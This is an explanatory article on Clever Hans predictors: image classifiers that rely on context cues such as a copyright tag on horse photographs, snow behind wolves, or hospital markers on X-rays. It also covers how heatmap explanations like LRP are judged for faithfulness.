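# Clever Hans predictors: image classifiers that rely on context, and why localisation tests misjudge their explanations

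## Clever Hans, image classifiers and heatmaps: the background

A Clever Hans predictor is a machine-learning model that gets the right answers on its test data by using a cue that merely accompanies what it is meant to recognise. The term is common in work on image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "horse" or "boat". Researchers often find such models using heatmaps, which score each part of a photograph by how much it contributed to the answer.

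Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, described a classifier that called photographs "horse" because of a copyright line in a lower corner. The heatmap correctly put its highest scores on that line. The pointing game, a popular test of heatmaps, would still mark the heatmap as wrong, even though the fault lies in the classifier, because the test counts a hit only when the highest-scoring point lies on the object that the label names. Samek and Müller (2019) pointed out this consequence in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

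### The horse

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who showed him daily, free of charge, in a Berlin courtyard. The horse answered questions by tapping his right forefoot and moving his head. When a visitor asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, reported that Hans also gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a table in which pairs of numbers stood for letters, worked out dates, and picked the note that spoiled a chord. He answered strangers even while von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to horses, looked for tricks and found none. Many people took the group's report to mean that Hans could think, though the group had not said so.

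Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf in Berlin, ran the decisive experiments that autumn. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer to the same kind of problem, alternating the two conditions so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the difference. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. In a separate series, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and compared trials in which the horse could see the questioner with trials in which he could not.

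| Task | Condition | Trials | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | Questioner knew the answer | 42 | 98% |
| Reading numerals | Nobody present knew | 49 | 8% |
| Finding a written word | Questioner knew its place | 14 | 100% |
| Finding a written word | Questioner did not know | 12 | 0% |
| Adding two numbers | Questioners knew the sum | 31 | 94% |
| Adding two numbers | Nobody present knew | 31 | 10% |
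| Tapping a number, with blinders | Hans saw the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| Tapping a number, with blinders | Hans did not see the questioner | 35 | 6% |

Pfungst classed eleven more blinder trials as undecided, because Hans strained so hard to see the questioner that Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had succeeded. In a series with smaller blinders, 39 of 108 trials were undecided, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which raises the success rate without sight from 24% to about 53% and makes it seem that the horse needed no visual cue.

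The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed, his head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated von Osten's jerk at a fifth of a millimetre at most. The questioners did not know they were doing this, and Pfungst was also unaware of it at first when he took the role himself. Hans could answer correctly even when the questioner's back was turned to him, so he did not need to see facial expressions, although later retellings often mention them.

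Pfungst then gave the cue on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, did not move until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result. They are perhaps the best evidence in the book, since the cue indicated a different number from the right answer and Hans followed the cue. The cue also explained behaviour that admirers had taken for intelligence. Hans tapped faster for large numbers because von Osten bent further forward for them.

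Von Osten was furious with the horse when it failed the first trials with blinders. By the next day he believed in Hans again, and he later forbade further experiments and went on exhibiting him. Pfungst thought it very unlikely that von Osten had deliberately trained the horse to respond to signals. He called the horse's skill "an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education". Hans was given bread and carrots for right answers, which he found by watching the questioner's head.

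Many experimenters have since used apparatus that limits their contact with the animals, a practice that *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* traces back to Hans. But Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many animal studies still passed peer review without proper controls for cueing.

However many questions Hans answered correctly, his answers could not show whether he was calculating or watching people's heads, because in nearly every lesson over four years he could see someone who knew the solution. Von Osten also kept strictly to his syllabus. Pfungst remarked that if von Osten had skipped ahead and asked for the logarithm of 1000, he would have been amazed to find that Hans needed no lessons for that either.

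### What an image classifier learns

An image classifier uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image's pixel values into a score for each category. Its developers start with images that people have labelled, and a training procedure changes the weights in small steps so that the correct label gets the highest score more often. Each label gives only the category, without marking which pixels belong to the object or stating what makes a bird a waterbird. Some collections also contain annotations, which are boxes or outlines that people drew around each object. Ordinary classifiers train without annotations, and researchers need them only to evaluate heatmaps.

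Test accuracy is the share of right answers on images that the developers kept out of training. Developers can use it to detect a classifier that has only memorised its training images. But they usually make the test set by splitting one collection in two, so the habits of the photographers and collectors show up in both parts. Suppose 95 of every 100 waterbirds in a collection appear against water, and 95 of every 100 landbirds against land. A classifier that ignored the bird and sorted images by background would reach a test accuracy of 95%. Its accuracy would fall to 50% on photographs in which both kinds of bird appear equally often against both backgrounds.

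The water in this example is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but may not do so where people use the model. Many authors call it a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, more formally defines a correlation between an input feature and the target as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation holds without exception. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on what people want from the model. For someone who wants to sort photographs by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird is the spurious cue.

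Such cues have two origins, according to the survey. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so this cue would remain even in a perfectly representative collection. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures comes from how the data was gathered. Gathering more data in the same way would remove neither cue.

A classifier can rely on the water even when the bird is in full view, because training favours whatever reduces the error, and a large patch of blue may be easier to learn than the shape of a bill. According to the survey, models also tend to rely on the spurious cue when it is less noisy than the relevant features. Very large models can memorise the few training images that lack the cue, so they can fit these exceptions without learning much about the bird.

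The context is everything in an image outside the object that the label names, including the background, other objects and added marks such as copyright lines. A classifier is context-reliant if its decisive evidence lies mostly in the context, and object-reliant if that evidence lies mostly inside the object.

### How a heatmap comes about

An explanation method computes a heatmap from a model and an image. One family of methods starts at the output and works back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced one of these, now known as LRP, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. A neural network computes its scores in layers of neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs from the layer below. LRP divides the output score for one category among the neurons that fed the output, in proportion to what each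 contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If a neuron is assigned a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2.

The total stays the same at every layer, a property that *What is relevant in a text document?* calls layer-wise conservation. The pixel scores therefore add up to the output:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here x is the image, with d input values, f(x) is the classifier's score for the category, and each R is the part of that score that LRP assigns to one input value. Positive values are evidence for the category, and negative values are evidence against it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* shows positive values in red and negative ones in blue. The paper also uses a version of the rule with an added constant, which keeps the division stable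 when contributions nearly cancel. The R values then add up only approximately to f(x).

Grad-CAM also works backwards, but it stops well before the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers hold stacks of feature maps. Each map is a small grid that records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such layer and computes, for every cell of every map, the gradient of the category's score: how much the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. The average gradient over a map becomes the weight of that map. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero:

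heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the feature maps and α₁, α₂ their weights. For two standard networks of the time, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM thus points to a region and cannot pick out single pixels, and unlike LRP scores its values do not add up to the output.

The other family treats the network as a closed box and alters the image. The simplest version is occlusion, in which the experimenter covers one patch, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. Repeating this for each patch produces a heatmap. Pfungst's use of blinders was a similar test. Samek and Müller describe several refinements. One replaces the patch with values sampled to fit the surrounding pixels, and another searches for the smallest alteration that lowers the score. A third, LIME, runs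 the classifier on many variants of the image and fits a simple model to the outputs. Occlusion and LIME need no access to the weights, but every variant requires another run. For one large network, LIME took several minutes per image, whereas LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass.

### Faithful and plausible

These methods can produce different heatmaps for the same prediction, so researchers need a standard for choosing between them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two standards that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. A faithful heatmap shows the evidence the model used, and a plausible one shows the evidence a person would expect it to use.

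The horse classifier relies on the copyright line in the image, so a heatmap that highlights that line is faithful, even though it looks absurd. A heatmap that covers the horse's head and legs looks sensible but misinforms anyone who relies on it. Von Osten's account of Hans was similarly misleading. It was plausible that a horse who answered sums correctly was doing arithmetic, but Hans was not.

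Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows the program's real reasoning. They also argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human-made reference answers don't help either, because they record what people think the model should do.

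An annotation is a reference answer of this kind. *EvalAttAI* (2023) therefore treats scores based on how many important pixels fall inside a human-drawn region as measures of plausibility. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains why plausibility is easily mistaken for faithfulness. The prior knowledge behind such scores is independent of the model, but a faithful explanation will still match it as long as the model works the way people expect.

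Measuring faithfulness directly is harder, because nobody can directly observe the process that a faithful explanation should match. Researchers use indirect checks, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input.

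## The PASCAL VOC classifier that recognised horses by a source tag

The horse classifier that relied on a copyright line was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The photographs show objects from twenty classes, such as horses, boats, aeroplanes and sofas, often several in one picture, with a box marking each object. A program gathered the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Samek and Müller note that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark, also called a source tag.

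Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues compared two classifiers on this collection in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016, first posted in December 2015) and came across the tag while looking at heatmaps. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues published further experiments on the same two classifiers.

### Two classifiers with nearly equal scores on horses

One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design than the neural network it was compared with. It shrinks the photograph to at most 480 pixels on the longer side, converts it to greyscale, and describes thousands of small overlapping patches by the directions of their edges. It compares these patches with a vocabulary of 256 typical patches learned from the training photographs. For each typical patch, it records how the photograph's patches deviate from it on average, which produces a long list of numbers called the Fisher vector. A linear classifier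 multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. Each class has its own set of weights, so the horse classifier only decides whether a photograph shows a horse.

The program makes such a list for the whole photograph, each of three strips and each of four quarters, then joins the eight lists end to end. A pattern in the lower left quarter therefore has separate weights from the same pattern elsewhere.

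The other classifier was a neural network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a much larger collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced its last layer with twenty outputs, one for each PASCAL VOC class, and continued training it on PASCAL VOC photographs, a step called fine-tuning. They scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on the longer side, padded it to a square by repeating its border pixels, and cut out five overlapping pieces. These pieces and their mirror images made 115,300 training pictures. They did not use the boxes to cut out the objects, because they wanted to see how much context the network would use.

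They scored both classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs that contain an object above those that do not. A classifier scores 100% on "horse" if it ranks every horse photograph above all the others. Averaged over the twenty classes, the network scored 72.12% and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99%. The network led by 24 points on sheep and by 35 on birds. On horses, it scored 81.60% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45%, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded the two had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

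### The tag

The two models' heatmaps for horses were very different. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed them with LRP, which they first had to extend to Fisher vectors. Their version divides the class score among the numbers in the Fisher vector, passes each number's share to the patches that produced that number, and spreads each patch's share evenly over its pixels. This last step makes the Fisher vector heatmaps coarser than the network's.

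On one horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. Almost all the positive scores in the Fisher vector heatmap were in the lower left corner, where the team then found the tag. To see whether this was typical, the team averaged the heatmaps for a random sample of horse photographs. The Fisher vector average was highest along the bottom and in the lower left corner, while the network's average was highest around the centre.

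The team then searched the collection and found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse photographs, in both the training and test sets. The tagged pictures came from a single online archive of horse photographs. Nobody seems to have noticed the tags for almost a decade. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that people who check such photographs look at the objects they expect to find and ignore the rest.

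A heatmap alone could not prove that the classifier relied on the tag, since LRP might have put the scores in the wrong place. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, and the high scores in the corner of its heatmap disappeared while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The edit hardly changed the network's prediction or heatmap.

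They also did the reverse, adding the tag to a picture of a sports car they had placed on a green meadow. The horse classifier correctly rejected the picture without the tag but classified it as a horse once the tag was added. This resembles the trials in which Pfungst deliberately gave Hans the cue for a wrong number. The meadow may have made the change easier, since grass is common in horse pictures, but it was in both versions and only the tag differed.

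These experiments used only a few pictures, so the team also divided the horse photographs in the test set into those with the tag and those without, and measured how many in each group each classifier recognised. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged photographs, while the tag made little difference to the network. This comparison is weaker evidence on its own, because photographs from one archive may share more than the tag, but it shows that the effect extended well beyond the edited examples.

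The tag cannot account for the whole score of 80.45%, because four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Many of the untagged photographs came from show-jumping events, and in those the Fisher vector heatmaps often highlighted the hurdles. In other photographs they highlighted the horse and rider. The classifier therefore used several strategies, and whether it relied on context depended on the photograph.

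Scores alone can also mislead about whether a classifier uses hurdles. Both classifiers did better on photographs with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. A horse photographed from the front in mid-jump has a tall, narrow outline, and the network found every horse in the group with the tallest and narrowest bounding boxes. Hurdles and this pose occur together, so comparing scores could not separate their effects.

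### Water and sky

The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, a pattern Lapuschkin and colleagues found in almost all the boat photographs. The network's heatmaps followed the outline of the boat. The scores were again fairly close, at 70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier and 77.20% for the network.

The team tried both classifiers on a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The network still detected evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck. The Fisher vector classifier detected strong evidence against "boat" in the picture and predicted "aeroplane" instead. The 2016 paper had predicted that the Fisher vector classifier's performance would fall drastically on boats out of the water. The shipwreck result fits that prediction, although one picture cannot show how large the fall would be.

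Boats often lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "boat". In several photographs, sailing boats and motor boats in front of the water received negative scores, while the open water and the unbroken horizon received positive ones. A boat below the horizon hides some of the water that the classifier was using as evidence. A person who blocked the view of the water also received negative scores, even though almost a third of the boat photographs contain people. But in one harbour scene, masts that crossed the horizon received positive scores.

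To recognise aeroplanes, the Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on sky in the upper left and upper right of the picture. It also used the aeroplane itself, presumably because of its sharp, high-contrast edges. Anything that interrupted the clear sky in the upper half, whether a tree or part of the aeroplane, received negative scores. Unlike the horse finding, this one rests on heatmaps alone.

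Water and sky would still be useful cues in a representative collection of images, whereas the tag came from the source of the pictures. Training treats all three cues alike because each helps to predict the label.

### The outside-inside relevance ratio

To compare context use across all twenty classes, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced the outside-inside relevance ratio in 2016. It divides the average heatmap score of the pixels outside the box by the average score of those inside:

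μ = (S_out / n_out) / (S_in / n_in)

S_out and S_in are the total scores outside and inside the box, and n_out and n_in are the numbers of pixels in those areas. If a photograph contains several objects of the class, all their boxes count as inside. The team averaged μ over all photographs of a class. A high value means the classifier relied heavily on context. The 2019 version includes only pixels with positive scores in both the totals and the pixel counts.

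Suppose a photograph consists of 100 equal cells, and the box around a boat covers 20 of them. The scores add up to 6 inside the box and 12 outside it. The average score is 6/20 = 0.3 inside and 12/80 = 0.15 outside, so the ratio is μ = 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. Two thirds of the evidence lies in the context, but μ is well below 1 because the context is four times as large as the box. For a box of this size, more than half of the evidence lies outside whenever μ is above 0.25. The ratio is therefore better suited to comparing two classifiers on the same photographs than to deciding whether one of them relies on context.

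The table gives the 2016 results for nine of the twenty classes, together with the averages over all twenty.

| Class | Average precision, Fisher vector | Average precision, network | Ratio, Fisher vector | Ratio, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
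| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 80.96% | 86.30% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Chair | 51.92% | 51.04% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Sofa | 49.31% | 49.48% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Dining table | 58.06% | 64.62% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| All twenty classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Boats and aeroplanes have the highest ratios for the Fisher vector classifier, which is consistent with the heatmaps of water and sky. The ratio for aeroplanes probably understates the classifier's use of context, because the box around a slim aircraft climbing at an angle contains a lot of sky, which the ratio counts as part of the object.

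The network's ratios are generally low, but its three highest, for chairs, sofas and dining tables, slightly exceed the Fisher vector classifier's. Photographs of living rooms often show these objects together, along with bottles and potted plants. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that this makes it hard for either classifier to learn what distinguishes a chair from its usual surroundings. The network therefore also learned features of the neighbouring objects, which lie outside the chair's box. The team speculated that classifiers perform better when they recognise the object itself. This fits the results for chairs and sofas, where the network had almost no advantage over the Fisher vector classifier, but the network also scored 92.43% on people and 87.07% on trains despite ratios of about 0.4.

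The Fisher vector classifier's ratio for horses is only 0.40, slightly below its average over all classes, so the source tag, the most famous cue in the collection, hardly shows up in this measure. This may be partly because the ratio is averaged over the class. If one horse photograph in five had a ratio of 1.2 because of its tag and the other four had ratios of 0.2, the average would be 0.4. The network's ratio for aeroplanes, 0.09, is the lowest of all, yet by grouping similar heatmaps the team later found that the network relied partly on the padding at the edges of the pictures.

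A classifier can also have a low ratio without having learned what an object looks like as a whole. The Fisher vector classifier has a ratio of 0.25 for sheep, but its heatmaps show that it recognised the texture of wool and ignored the animal's exact shape. Wool lies inside the box, so it counts as evidence from the object. The network used the outline of the sheep and scored far higher.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that, among networks trained on ImageNet, the deeper and more accurate GoogleNet used much less context than the model they had fine-tuned for PASCAL VOC. The ratios were higher overall on ImageNet, but many of its boxes cover much less of the object, so part of the object counts as context. The ratio therefore depends on both the classifier and how people drew the boxes.

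All these readings hold only if the heatmaps are faithful. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, also used the ratio to measure how important context is to a classifier. If LRP had put scores on the water by mistake, a value of 1.08 for boats would reflect an error in the method, not the classifier's use of context. The team therefore tested the Fisher vector heatmaps before computing any ratios. They replaced image features with random ones, starting with the highest-scoring features, and the prediction fell faster than when they replaced features in random order. Beating a random order is a modest result for an explanation method. The tag experiments are more convincing, because removing or adding the tag changed the prediction in the way the heatmap implied.

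Like a localisation test, the ratio compares a heatmap with a box. Lapuschkin and colleagues trusted the heatmap and took high scores outside the box to show what the classifier relied on, whereas a localisation test counts those scores as errors in the heatmap.

### Why training led to the tag

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the labels. The loss for "horse" depends only on whether the classifier gets each photograph right, not on whether the evidence came from the animal or the corner of the picture. Tags appeared on a fifth of the horse photographs and were distinctive of that class, so a large weight on the tag's lettering reduced the loss on many horse photographs and did little to increase it on others. The tag also looks much the same in every picture, whereas horses vary in colour, pose and distance from the camera.

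*Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a paper on predicting which mutations cause cancer, describes the same problem in general terms. What a model learns depends on its training data and loss, and a misleading pattern in the data can raise its scores on both the training and test sets. The paper distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and does worse on new examples. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the horse classifier had "overfitted" PASCAL VOC, but they put the word in quotation marks. The classifier did well on new photographs from the same collection because those had tags too, so its fault would appear only on photographs from elsewhere. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026), a review covering fields from medical imaging to finance, likewise attributes the effect to the way people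 train, evaluate and deploy AI systems.

This explains why a classifier can learn the tag, but not why the Fisher vector classifier learned it and the network did not. Lapuschkin and colleagues pointed to the PASCAL VOC 2007 training set, which was fairly small and lacked variety. Some classes had few examples, and some often appeared together. With so little variety, few photographs would penalise a classifier for using the context.

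Dividing each photograph into strips and quarters made the Fisher vector classifier rely more on the tags. The division usually improves accuracy because it records roughly where things are. But it also lets training put weight on one area, and the tags were nearly always at the bottom or bottom left. A tag that fills 1% of the photograph fills 4% of its quarter, so it affects that quarter's average more than the average for the whole picture. The team thought the division had also led the classifier to rely on water at the bottom and sky at the top.

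The network was pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC. Many ImageNet categories overlap with PASCAL VOC classes, including "zebra", "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse) and several kinds of cat, so the network could already detect the shapes of such animals in a large and varied set of photographs. Fine-tuning mostly had to regroup what the network had learned under twenty new labels, and the tag offered little further improvement.

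These reasons are plausible, but the comparison cannot show how much each one contributed. The two classifiers differed in design, in pretraining, and in the size and resolution of their input images. The Fisher vector classifier was also trained on the 2007 edition of the collection, and the network on the 2012 edition. To isolate the effect of ImageNet pretraining, one would have to train the same network on the same photographs with and without it.

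A later experiment shows that the tag can also mislead a deep network. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a network trained to score how unusual an image is, with ImageNet photographs as the normal examples and PASCAL VOC horses as the unusual ones. The heatmaps should have highlighted the horses, but they gave higher scores to the tags, and the network also responded strongly to bars, grids and fences. As the paper points out, the network had no information during training that these useful features would be unwanted later. The setup may have increased its reliance on the tag, because any feature that distinguished one collection from the other helped to reduce the loss.

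## Other documented cases of classifiers relying on context

The source tag affected one class in one collection. Researchers have found similar faults in classifiers for wildlife photographs, X-rays, brain scans and sound recordings. These classifiers relied on cues such as the scenery behind an animal, markers that hospital staff add to an X-ray, and traces of the scanner or archive an image came from.

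In some cases, researchers changed the cue and the prediction changed with it. In others, they showed only that the cue was available, which is weaker evidence because a classifier might not use everything in an image that predicts the label.

### Scene background

The best-known case is a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. It comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Retellings often omit that the team trained the classifier badly on purpose, hand-picking 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

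To test whether people would notice the cue, the team showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can help people notice a cue, but it does not measure how often classifiers learn such cues by accident. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) nevertheless lists both the wolves and the horse tag as examples of spurious correlations in popular datasets.

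*LIMEtree* (2020) questions LIME's explanation of the husky photograph. LIME hid parts of the picture by filling them with their average colour, which for snow is off-white, so the hidden snow still looked like snow. When the *LIMEtree* team used black instead, LIME gave a different explanation. The objection applies to the heatmap, which depends partly on what the experimenter uses to cover each patch. The team tested a different classifier, one that could also answer "chihuahua", so the 60 photographs remain good evidence that the original wolf-or-husky classifier followed the snow.

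Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied the effect of background on a much larger scale and without hand-picking photographs. They used camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when triggered by heat or movement, so the background at each site hardly changes and no photographer chooses the scene. Their dataset had 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten sites and tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. The new sites were in the same region and had the same kinds of animal.

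| Input to the network | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal's box | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error more than doubled at new sites. One possible reason is that each site has its own mix of species, so a network that recognises the site can use it to predict the species. But the error also more than doubled when the images were cropped to the animal's bounding box, so context outside the box cannot explain the whole gap. The crops still contain some vegetation, and sites also differ in lighting and camera type. Beery and colleagues did not edit any backgrounds, so their results are stronger evidence that error rises at new sites than that any particular cue causes the rise.

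They also gave three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. It recognised the cow on an alpine pasture with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among its top five labels. *WildIng* (2026) combines the camera-trap collection with photographs from the Serengeti to test how well a model performs when the region changes.

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) found that models can use context even when their training annotations show where each object is. They studied object detectors, which learn to draw a box around each object, and segmentation models, which learn to outline it pixel by pixel. In one of their examples, a hurdle contributed to the model's outline of a horse. The annotations specify where the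 outline should go, but the model can use evidence from anywhere in the picture to draw it.

### Marks added when the image was made

Hospital staff often add a letter or a metal token to an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these laterality markers differs between hospitals, so a classifier could use them to tell sick patients from healthy ones when a training set draws the two groups from different places.

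Many COVID-19 classifiers from 2020 were trained on X-rays that came from one source for patients with COVID-19 and another for patients without it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a training set the same way to see what such a classifier learns. They took 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from an archive of images collected from publications and websites. They used an archive of about 112,000 X-rays from a single American hospital for the patients without COVID-19. Any consistent difference between the two archives therefore predicted the label perfectly.

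The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, as well as arrows that appeared only in the COVID-19 archive. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between images. Giving an X-ray a marker typical of the COVID-19 archive raised its predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients were positioned differently in the two archives.

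The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the loss. Some of the Spanish patients had tested positive but had no signs of the disease on their X-rays, yet the loss remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals. The networks had probably also learned something about the disease, but the team concluded that this accounted for only a minority of their performance.

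Other collections contain similar marks. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports disk-shaped markers that appeared consistently in the COVID-19 X-rays from one source. Photographs of skin can contain rulers or coloured patches. If doctors put rulers mainly beside moles that worry them, a classifier can learn to treat the ruler as evidence of cancer. A classifier trained on such a collection could use these marks, but only a test like the marker swap can show that it does.

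### Traces of where and how the data were collected

A classifier can recognise the source of an image even without a visible mark. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Part of the difference arose because many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward, and part because the hospital's labelling procedure also counted cases in which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

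The team measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Ranking the X-rays by hospital, without looking at them at all, gives an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the others did. If one picks an X-ray of each kind at random, the chance that the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH is 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%. The ranking is right for all these pairs. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and the ranking can only guess:

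AUC ≈ 0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86

When Zech and colleagues scored the network on each hospital separately, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Networks trained at just one of the hospitals scored about the same at that hospital (0.802 and 0.750, respectively). The high combined score therefore probably came from telling the hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor who works at one of them.

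To test this explanation, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
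| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it scored at the training hospitals, but its scores in Indiana were lower than with equal rates. The Indiana figures are uncertain because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The experiment is still strong evidence, because the team varied the cue directly.

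A second network, which Zech and colleagues trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens in the corners. These heatmaps come from the network that identified hospitals, although Delzer and Bender write that a pneumonia model based its predictions on hospital-specific markers. When the team divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The network therefore did not need the tokens, and removing them would leave many other traces of the hospital, perhaps from the scanner or from image compression.

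Training at a single hospital does not solve the problem either. Another network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards without error, because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

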